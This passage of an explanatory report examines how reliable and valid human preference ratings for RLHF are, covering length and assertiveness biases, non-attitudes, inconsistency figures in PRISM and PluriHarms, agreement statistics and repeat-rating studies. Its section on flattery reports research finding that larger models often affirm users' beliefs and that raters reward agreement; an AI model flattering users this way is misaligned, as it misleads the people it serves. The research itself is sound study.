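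The length effect varies considerably. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people favoured longer responses most often in Hindi, where they chose the longer one as more relevant 85.6% of the time. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that listeners were less sensitive to length than readers of the same content. A single penalty for length would therefore probably overcorrect some ratings and undercorrect others.

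### Confidence and flattery

In *Human feedback is not gold standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo varied how assertively models wrote and found that this skewed the number of factual errors people noticed. Assertiveness can cause both kinds of validity failure at once, because raters favour it for its own sake and it makes errors harder for them to see.

The basic findings on flattery are also a few years old. Perez and colleagues, as summarised by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, found that larger models were often more sycophantic, meaning more likely to affirm users' beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, which connected sycophancy to the ratings used in training. Some of this preference is justified, because users are often right and a good answer will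 then agree with them. It becomes a validity failure when raters prefer a response for agreeing with the user even though the user is wrong.

Flattery may affect ratings more when the rater is the person being flattered. A contractor judging someone else's conversation has little reason to enjoy the flattery in it. But participants in PRISM, the feedback dataset from the first section, rated replies to their own prompts, so any flattery in those replies was aimed at them.

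### Whether there is a judgement to measure

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters sometimes have no judgement to record, not even a biased one. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave answers that looked almost random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference while answering, using whatever comes to mind. For example, the same treatment sounds better when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate.

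Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types and apply them to 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave the same reply very different scores:

| Type | Meaning | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A non-committal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
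| Measurement artefact | The score comes from confusion, carelessness or a faulty rating task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

They recommend training on genuine preferences, discarding or down-weighting non-attitudes, and improving the questions or instructions that produce the other two types.

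Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can each produce random or systematic error. If people without an opinion choose at random, their errors average out over many ratings, but if they share a habit, such as picking the longer answer, the error recurs and becomes part of J. Error from constructed preferences averages out if different considerations come to mind each time, but not if the rating form always draws attention to the same one.

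### What the inconsistency figures measure

Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 people who chose their own topics, with an emphasis on values and controversy. According to a follow-up, *PRISM-X* (2026), the participants rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that hid the underlying score of 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers chose many borderline prompts, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels.

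Ghafouri and colleagues counted a rater as inconsistent when the rater's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The median inconsistency rate per rater was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. They conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few careless people.

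The PRISM figures probably exaggerate how inconsistent raters are. PRISM participants began by rating up to four models' replies to the same prompt, so pairs with matching prompts can contain different replies, and it isn't inconsistent to score a good reply higher than a bad one. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had the same prompt and the same reply. The median of 56.4% seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts, where the overall rate was 54.9%. Many of those pairs probably also contain different replies.

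The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It rests on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers expected one prompt to be rated more harmful than the other. When they later classified the responses, they treated a difference of more than 15 points in the expected direction as consistent. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases had a difference like this.

The three pairs that made essentially the same request in different words are more informative. Raters' scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. For a pair of questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22.2% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences nearly cancelled, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. The averages were further apart, at 79.6 and 64.7, for two requests about running a nuclear reactor with its safety systems overridden.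 Adding more similar raters would not remove that gap. However, the request with the lower average mentioned maximising power output, so some raters may have seen a real difference in intent.

The 44 PRISM cases are the strictest test, because the rater, prompt, reply and model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases where they differed by at least 15. The cases therefore show that large differences occur, but not how often, and they can't be used to estimate test-retest reliability. In some cases, the rater may also have given both scores in the same turn. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two samples from the same model at each turn, and if the samples were identical, a participant may have scored them differently just to pick one.

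The classification also required interpretation, because it depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about each exchange. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, which helps explain why all 18 generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. A rater who gave scores of 89 and then 15 to an accurate answer about burying a geocache might have had no preference, or might have misread the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that different mental states can produce the same scores.

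More broadly, they argue that these problems are worst for questions about values. Only four of the 44 cases were about values, while 26 were small talk or factual questions. That isn't strong evidence against their argument, since greetings are more likely to recur word for word.

### The 13-point gap and the flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters are more lenient about harm. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If unstable ratings do tend to be more lenient, averaging them won't remove the bias.

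This analysis measures inconsistency without repeated items. It divides the variance of a rater's scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for random sets of prompts from the same rater. Suppose one person scores five prompts on a theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to their severity, and another gives all five 90. If their scores vary equally on other prompts, the first person has a higher inconsistency ratio and an average score on the theme that is 40 points lower. Distinguishing carefully between prompts could therefore produce at least part of the reported relationship, especially as PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts of varying severity.

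The headline claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm classification of 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, 17 of the 150 prompts changed classification when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the 18.6% figure. Only the 17, or 11.3%, would result from filtering out the inconsistent raters. Many of the prompts were borderline by design, so even a random split of the raters would flip some of them.

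Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections. One is that richer statistical models could account for the errors, for instance by estimating each rater's reliability. They reply that the response types need different treatment and that the errors tend to go in one direction. The first point is stronger, because the second depends on the 13-point result. Another objection is that errors average out at scale. They answer that errors caused by wording or context may not, and the reactor pair supports this somewhat.

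Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. This is some evidence against blaming inattention, though passing a check doesn't rule out a lapse on another item. They argue that study design can limit the cost of repeat testing, since even a small set of repeated items is informative. They accept that human ratings may matter less as training relies more on checkable answers, but note that these ratings remain central to safety training and evaluation. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in RLHF data generally, or whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

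Even after these corrections, some people clearly give very different scores to the same text, or to the same request worded differently. The evidence for a consistent bias towards leniency is much weaker.

### When "helpful" means different things

Repeat testing also misses what psychologists call measurement non-invariance, where the same question measures different things in different people. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If they compare a detailed answer with a comforting one today and again next month, each may make the same choice both times, since their meanings haven't changed. Their test-retest reliability would then be perfect, because a retest compares each rater only with themselves.

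Comparing raters' judgements shows that they disagree, but not why. They may understand "helpful" differently, or they may understand it the same way but want different things. Clearer instructions would fix a misunderstanding, but a difference in values requires deciding whose values count.

Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. Those groups may perceive different amounts of harm or define "harm" differently.

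Test designers check for non-invariance with differential item functioning analysis. They match people from different groups who have similar overall scores, then look for items on which the groups still differ. Interviews can then show how people understood those items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend both methods but didn't apply them to PRISM or PluriHarms, so their case for non-invariance in RLHF relies on argument and on evidence from other kinds of survey.

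### Beliefs about the model and the state of the rater

Raters may also consider what a model will do with their feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better only if the car drives skilfully. A rater who overestimates the car's skill may reward the cliff road, and training could then produce a car that tries to take it and falls off.

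To see whether such beliefs affect choices, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and analysed responses from 138 of them, split equally into three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips, but faster and more riskily in one. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

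The result shows that information about an agent can change how people rate the same behaviour. It doesn't fully establish that beliefs about ability are the cause, since watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general. The analysis also used only choices that people made with extremely high confidence, and nobody rated text. Ratings of chatbots could plausibly shift in a similar way, because a rater who trusts a model's medical knowledge may reward specific dosages that would be dangerous from a less accurate model.

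In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues found that an agent usually, but not always, scored higher when the simulated rater had correct beliefs about the agent's control over its moves. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 if the rater knew this and −8.45 if the rater assumed perfect control. But when only 10% of moves were random, the agent scored higher if the rater wrongly assumed perfect control (3.11 against 1.47).

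A rater's own condition could also change what they reward. As the first section described, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that lasting stress may lead raters to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people under such stress, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. The overall preference for that response then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

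If colleagues' states are also correlated, their ratings contain less information than the same number of independent ratings. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to estimate precisely but doesn't change its average size.

These values are all illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on raters' states. Most of the evidence they cite about psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. Their planned pilot would test measures of models' emotional style, but it couldn't show whether that style came from raters. A better test would be to follow individual raters through their shifts and check whether their choices drift in ways that changes in topic, model and instructions don't explain.

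### Estimating validity without observing value

Tasks with checkable answers offer the most direct test of validity. Researchers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and count how often raters prefer the correct one. The result is hard to generalise, because developers rely on human judgement mostly where answers can't be checked. Someone who reliably spots errors in arithmetic may be a poor judge of legal advice.

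Real-world outcomes can be misleading too. Yang and colleagues considered judging legal briefs by which side won, and pointed out that a strong brief can lose because the facts are against it.

Expert criteria are another option, but they also need validating. Yang and colleagues had lawyers score documents against detailed rubrics written by other legal experts. Rankings based on the rubrics had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the intended order of quality, compared with 0.91 for rankings based on simple comparisons. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics often failed to separate the documents. However, the simple comparisons benefited from the link between quality and length, and the intended order is only a proxy for value.

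An experiment can also reveal a bias without measuring V. Researchers can change one feature that shouldn't matter and see whether ratings change, as Ghafouri and colleagues did with wording in a survey of 15 people. This works only for biases that someone has thought to test, and only if the change doesn't affect quality.

Disagreement between methods can help to find biases that nobody suspected. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared human choices in an Anthropic dataset with a reward model's scores and with labels from GPT-4 Turbo. In 18% of the pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the response people had rejected, both before and after training on the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in 34% of those pairs, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model favoured the chosen response both times. The human choices in the disputed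 pairs are worth rechecking, though the two language models may also be wrong in the same way about what is helpful.

With three methods, it is possible to put a number on validity. Suppose raters, expert criteria and later outcomes each reflect value, and that their errors are unrelated. By the product rule from the previous section, the correlation between any two methods equals the product of their correlations with V. Writing r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ for the three observed correlations, after correcting for random error, the validity of the first method is

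corr(V, J) = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃)

If raters correlate at 0.48 with the expert criteria and 0.40 with outcomes, and the criteria and outcomes correlate at 0.30, the raters' validity is √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.80. This estimate assumes that the errors in the three measures are unrelated. If raters and experts both liked long answers, their correlation might rise from 0.48 to 0.60, which would raise the estimated validity to 0.89 even though the raters had become no better at recognising value.

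## From judgements to recorded ratings: what rater agreement data show

Researchers can measure random error directly by collecting more than one rating of the same responses, although they can only estimate validity indirectly. Ratings from different people show how much raters agree, and repeated ratings from one person show how consistent that person is. Much preference data allows neither check, because one rater judged each comparison once. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that both PRISM and Anthropic's public helpful-harmless data have a single rater per prompt.

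### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the easiest statistic to understand, but it depends on how often raters would agree by luck. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 responses as harmless or harmful:

| | Rater 2: harmless | Rater 2: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmless | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater 1: harmful | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 responses. But each calls 94% of responses harmless, so two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in online comments, gives the standard formula:

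κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. The low value is fair, because the raters agreed on only two of the ten responses that at least one of them flagged as harmful. If each rater had called half the responses harmful, with 46 in each agreeing cell, raw agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84.

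A real and more extreme case comes from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use remembered preferences. Two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. Kappa was exactly 0 because chance agreement was also 99.5%. When one rater accepts everything, chance agreement equals the other rater's acceptance rate.

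Forced choices between two responses mostly avoid this problem. If the two responses are shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, the same as the simpler correction described earlier. Agreement of 73% therefore gives a kappa of 0.46, while Sheppard's formula gives a reliability of 0.66.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can give large disagreements more weight than small ones, as weighted kappa does for pairs of raters. With quadratic weights, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Alpha is as sensitive as kappa to uneven label frequencies. On one dimension of *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a dataset about relationships between people, annotators gave identical labels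 86% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.64.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores and estimates reliability directly. Researchers can report it for one rater or for the average of k raters, and the two can be far apart. If one rater has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k independent raters:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.996 for the average of their scores, which matches the intraclass correlation that the study reports. Both values are excellent, but if each rater's reliability were only 0.40, the average of nine raters would still have a reliability of 0.86. A developer who bought one label per comparison would then be training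 on labels with a reliability of 0.40.

The same caution applies to *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied preferences about how chatbots place adverts in their answers. The researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and compared the results, obtaining reliabilities of 0.975 when the adverts carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. These figures measure how reproducible the aggregate preferences are, and individual raters could still disagree often. The researchers point out that the figures aren't a ceiling on human performance.

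### Agreement in preference datasets

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 over 40,476 comparisons, the highest agreement in recent public data. More than 6,400 raters took part, and those judging science or coding tasks needed a relevant degree or work experience. Three to five people rated each comparison on a six-point scale. The researchers then kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points.

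This kind of selection raises agreement even when the ratings contain no information. Suppose five raters toss coins to choose between two responses. At least three coins must land the same way, so keeping the three ratings that agree most always produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale and disappears when only three people rated a comparison. Still, 0.890 describes the filtered labels, not the reliability of an individual rater.

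*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset from the same group, gives some idea of the size of the effect. Weighted kappa for its helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings and removed raters who often disagreed with others. Dropping the 10% or so of samples with the largest remaining disagreements raised it to 0.791. By then, the researchers and their contractor had excluded about half of all the ratings. Clearer guidelines probably made raters more consistent, but the published figures don't separate that improvement from the effect of excluding ratings.

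*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the individual ratings, including those that the filtering had removed. It treated the difference between a rater's helpfulness scores for two responses as a preference and found a weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Part of the drop comes from the subtraction, because a difference between two scores contains the errors of both. The kappa was only 0.268 for MultiPref, where raters compared the responses directly. In MultiPref, 227 people judged 10,461 pairs, with two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with relevant graduate degrees on each pair (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Raters preferred opposite responses, and at least one expressed more than a slight preference, on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

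Agreement varies widely across smaller recent studies. *SHARD* (2026) asked three crowdworkers which of two responses was more helpful for each of 50 prompts and found a kappa of 0.48. *TaP* (2025), which also let raters declare a tie, found nearly 80% agreement on 300 prompts. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) asked crowdworkers to assess how well each of 900 chatbot responses supported the user's agency. It compared each crowdworker's assessment with the average of the others' for the same response and found an alpha of just 0.320.

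Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional graphic designers to rank images from four AI models, with five designers judging each set, and found an alpha of about 0.19. They also mention DesignPref, a dataset in which 20 designers compared app and website designs, with an alpha of 0.25. Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling for a single designer's agreement with the majority at 74.1%, but the majority probably includes that designer's own vote, in which case five people tossing coins would score about 69%.

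Two benchmarks used more conventional chatbot tasks. In *HREF* (2024), four screened raters judged which response followed an instruction better. In *RMB* (2024), students judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately and agreed considerably more about harmlessness.

Researchers most often quote older agreement figures. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and contractors and researchers compared summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, but a separate, unscreened group agreed with each other slightly more often. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning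 from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic chose crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the model rather than for agreement.

| Dataset or study | Task | Raters | Agreement | Implied reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Rank four designs | Five professional designers per set | Alpha about 0.19 | – |
| *SHARD*, 2026 | More helpful response, or tie | Three crowdworkers per pair | Kappa 0.48 | – |
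| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Preference on a six-point scale | Three to five per pair, closest three kept | Weighted kappa 0.890, filtered | – |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Better response, or tie | Human annotators | Nearly 80% | – |
| MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Better response, or tie | Four per pair, half with graduate degrees | Weighted kappa 0.268, unfiltered | – |
| HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Difference between two helpfulness scores | Three to five per pair | Weighted kappa 0.389, unfiltered | – |
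| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Helpfulness score | Three to five per response, closest three kept | Weighted kappa 0.791, filtered | – |
| *HREF*, 2024 | Better response to an instruction | Four per pair | 67.0%, each rater against the others | – |
| *RMB*, 2024 | More helpful or more harmless response | Students | 70% helpful, 86% harmless | 0.59 and 0.90 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Ranking of responses | About 40 contractors, plus a held-out group | 72.6%, held-out group 77.3% | 0.65 and 0.76 |
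| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 | More helpful and honest response | Crowdworkers against researchers | About 63% | 0.40, across two groups |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | Better summary | Contractors with each other, researchers with each other | 72% and 73% | 0.64 and 0.66 |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019 | Best of four | Researchers with each other | About 60% | – |

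The last column applies Sheppard's formula to agreement rates on pairs. Most of the values lie between about 0.6 and 0.75, so roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the variance in one rater's impressions would be error. The harmlessness judgements in *RMB* would contain less error.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Anthropic's 63% has to be interpreted differently from the other figures because it compares two groups, researchers and crowdworkers. It depends on how reliable each group is and on whether they have the same standards. Suppose they did, and the researchers had a reliability of 0.66, as in the summarisation data. By the attenuation formula, the crowdworkers' reliability would be 0.40² / 0.66, or about 0.24, and two crowdworkers would agree only 58% of the time. If the two groups had different standards, the crowdworkers could be considerably more reliable. *Reward-Robust RLHF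 in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found about 70% consistency between ordinary annotators and domain experts, which is ambiguous for the same reason.

Allowing ties lowers the agreement expected by chance, and excluding them changes which comparisons are counted. About 26% of MultiPref annotations are ties. If raters declared ties at that rate and otherwise chose at random, they would give the same answer 34% of the time, not 50%. An agreement rate of 67% with ties is therefore equivalent to 75% without them, since each is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The summarisation researchers excluded any comparison where either person was indifferent. This probably raises the agreement rate, since people are most often indifferent when two responses are close. Offering more options also lowers chance agreement. With four options, as in the 2019 study, it is 25%, so 60% agreement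 is about as far above chance, proportionally, as 73% on a forced choice between two.

Training raters can also raise agreement by teaching them one particular standard. While collecting *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training safer models, researchers and annotators disagreed about whether a response had to be correct to count as harmless, and about how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control. After the researchers revised their criteria and discussed cases with the annotation team almost daily, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. The annotators had become better at applying the researchers' definition of harm, which improves the labels only if that definition is good.

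Discussing individual cases has an even larger effect. In the summarisation study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. People's errors are no longer independent once they have discussed an answer, so the reliability of 0.99 that Sheppard's formula would give here can't be trusted, because the formula assumes independent errors.

In the same study, taking the majority choice of three contractors raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on comparisons that several contractors had judged. The size of this gain depends on how raters disagree. If contractors had been unanimous on some pairs and chosen at random on the rest, a majority vote would have gained nothing. If 83% of people had favoured the same side on every pair, it would have raised agreement to 78%. Under the normal model, agreement would have risen to about 75%. All three predictions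 treat a researcher as one more contractor. The observed 77% is closest to the second prediction, which suggests that most people favoured one side of a typical disputed pair, and that individual raters often chose the other.

### The same person twice

Agreement rates between people reflect both lasting differences of taste and momentary error. Researchers can separate the two by asking the same person again, and have occasionally done so. The repeated ratings in PRISM don't establish how often people change their minds, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases where the scores differed.

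*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a cleaner test. Participants extracted a profile and recent queries from their own ChatGPT accounts, then compared answers that used those details with answers that didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original preference | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
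| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Random error would produce this pattern. When someone finds one answer much better, only a large error on the second occasion would reverse their choice. But the study is small. Even if all the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from 41% to 74% for slight ones, so the difference could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is greater because the comparisons came from only ten people.

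The rates also look worse than they are because participants could answer "about the same", and a repeat that moved to that option counted as a failure to choose the same side. Participants chose that option in 18% of the judgements the researchers kept from the main study. Someone answering at random with that share of ties would match their earlier side only 41% of the time. However, the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, which should have made repeated choices steadier than usual.

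The overall self-agreement rate of 68% is lower than the 72.6% agreement between different contractors for InstructGPT. The two studies used very different pairs, so this difference doesn't show that people agree with others more than with themselves. If everyone judges the same pairs and two raters share only part of their lasting taste, one person's repeated ratings should agree at least as often as ratings from two people.

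*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of consistency. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Later, they saw some of the pairs again in reversed order.

| Judgement | Alpha between raters | Two raters within one point | Same rater, identical score | Same rater within one point |
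|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 0.373 | 78.1% | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.329 | 81.5% | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Similarity of form | 0.606 | 84.1% | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

Similarity of meaning had the lowest alpha between raters, yet it was the judgement that individuals reproduced most often. People seem to have held fairly stable but different ideas of what it takes for two texts to mean the same thing. Raters judged similarity rather than which response was better, and there were only 24 repeats per question. Still, on the same scale, individuals came within one point of their own earlier scores clearly more often than two raters came within one point of each other.

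Ratings that are stable over three days may still change over longer periods. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated a set of images and re-rated some of them six months later. Weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most changes were no larger than one point. The researchers inspected the inconsistent cases and concluded that the rater had mostly become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. Such a change of standard affects many ratings in the same direction.

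### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, replaces the single error term with several. Stanford AIMS Lab sets it out for benchmarks, where the aim is to tell AI models apart. In preference data the aim is to tell responses apart, so responses take the models' place:

variance of ratings = response + rater + rater-by-response + occasion + residual

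| Component | Where it comes from | Effect on a comparison of two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Differences in quality that raters on average perceive | This is what the comparison should detect |
| Rater | Some people score everything more harshly | Cancels out if the same person judges both |
| Rater-by-response | A person's lasting taste for certain responses | Remains, but averages out over different raters |
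| Occasion | Standards that shift from one day or month to another | Cancels out if both responses move equally |
| Residual | Lapses and passing moods | Remains, but averages out over any repeated ratings |

A fuller version also includes interactions with the occasion, for example when a person becomes stricter about one type of error. Here the residual includes these interactions, but such changes can last, so they may not average out within one round of rating.

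The rater component can be large. In *TASTE*, the strictest designer flagged 26% of images for major departures from the prompt, and the most lenient flagged 3%. Those differences matter a great deal when the flags are used as absolute scores, but much less when the same designer compares two images. Comparisons have a similar problem, because a rater may favour whichever response appears first. In HelpSteer3, the average preference was almost exactly zero on a scale from −3 to 3, so raters showed little position bias overall, though opposite biases in different raters would also average to zero.

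The summarisation researchers checked for drift over time. Most batches of work included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones, and the researchers tracked how often contractors preferred each. The proportions stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence against contractors drifting together on that kind of comparison.

Suppose that 50% of the variance in impressions of the difference between two responses comes from the responses themselves and that 20% comes from raters' lasting individual tastes (the rater-by-response component), with the remaining 30% residual. Two different people's impressions share only the response component, so they correlate at 0.50, and the two people choose the same side 67% of the time. If the same person rates the pair twice, the two impressions also share the taste component, which raises the correlation to 0.70 and the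 agreement to 75%.

Asking five people once each then gives an average with a reliability of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20/5 + 0.30/5), or 0.83. Asking one person five times gives 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.30/5), or 0.66. Asking that person more times could raise the reliability to at most about 0.71.

These calculations treat the average view of all raters as J. If J is one user's own judgement, as in the memory study, that user's lasting taste counts as part of J, and the reliability of a single rating rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

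Estimating all the components also requires repeated ratings, in which the same person rates the same item more than once. Without them, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, the interaction can't be separated from the residual, because we can't tell from a single rating whether a person's unusual choice was a settled taste or a slip. Having many raters per item helps estimate the other components. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each response and each pair of responses in its human study, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts. Adding even a few hundred repeated ratings to such a dataset would make it possible to estimate all the main components properly.

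### Reliability depends on the responses

As with the bathroom scale and the jockeys, ratings are less reliable when the responses are close in quality, even if the raters' errors stay the same size. If reliability is 0.66, true differences account for 0.66 of the variance and errors for 0.34. Halving the true variance lowers reliability to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.34), or 0.49, and agreement falls from 73% to 66%. Halving it again lowers reliability to 0.33 and agreement to 61%.

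HelpSteer2 is a good example because the same people scored five qualities of each response. The first two numerical columns below are published figures. The last two are estimates, based on the assumptions that weighted kappa equals the reliability of one rater and that each published score is the average of three ratings.

| Quality | Standard deviation of scores | Weighted kappa | Estimated true variance | Estimated error variance |
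|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 0.791 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| Correctness | 1.27 | 0.793 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| Verbosity | 0.76 | 0.548 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.427 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.428 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The estimated rater errors were practically the same size for coherence and helpfulness, although kappa was much lower for coherence. Coherence had a low kappa because nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for raters to detect. Filtering by helpfulness scores may have inflated the kappa for helpfulness, but coherence already had a much lower kappa before the filtering (0.169, against 0.465 for helpfulness).

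*Learning to summarize from human feedback* has the best data on how agreement varies with the closeness of the two options. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a baseline model's summary and a human-written one. These rates imply reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.81. If the researchers' errors were equally large in both cases, the variance of the true quality differences was about five times greater for the easy comparisons.

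The hardest case is common, because developers who collect new ratings during training often ask raters to compare two responses from the current policy. If the policy's responses become more alike as it improves, later ratings will be less reliable than earlier ones, even if the raters are just as careful.

Agreement on Anthropic's data may be low partly because the paired responses, which came from models of the same family, were similar. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared numerical representations of the responses' content and found that pairs in Anthropic's dataset were much more alike than pairs in UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset. However, similar content doesn't always mean similar quality, since two nearly identical answers can differ in one important fact. Qiu and colleagues also found that this type of similarity score correlated at only 0.42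 with people's judgements of shared meaning, and had no significant correlation with their judgements of form.

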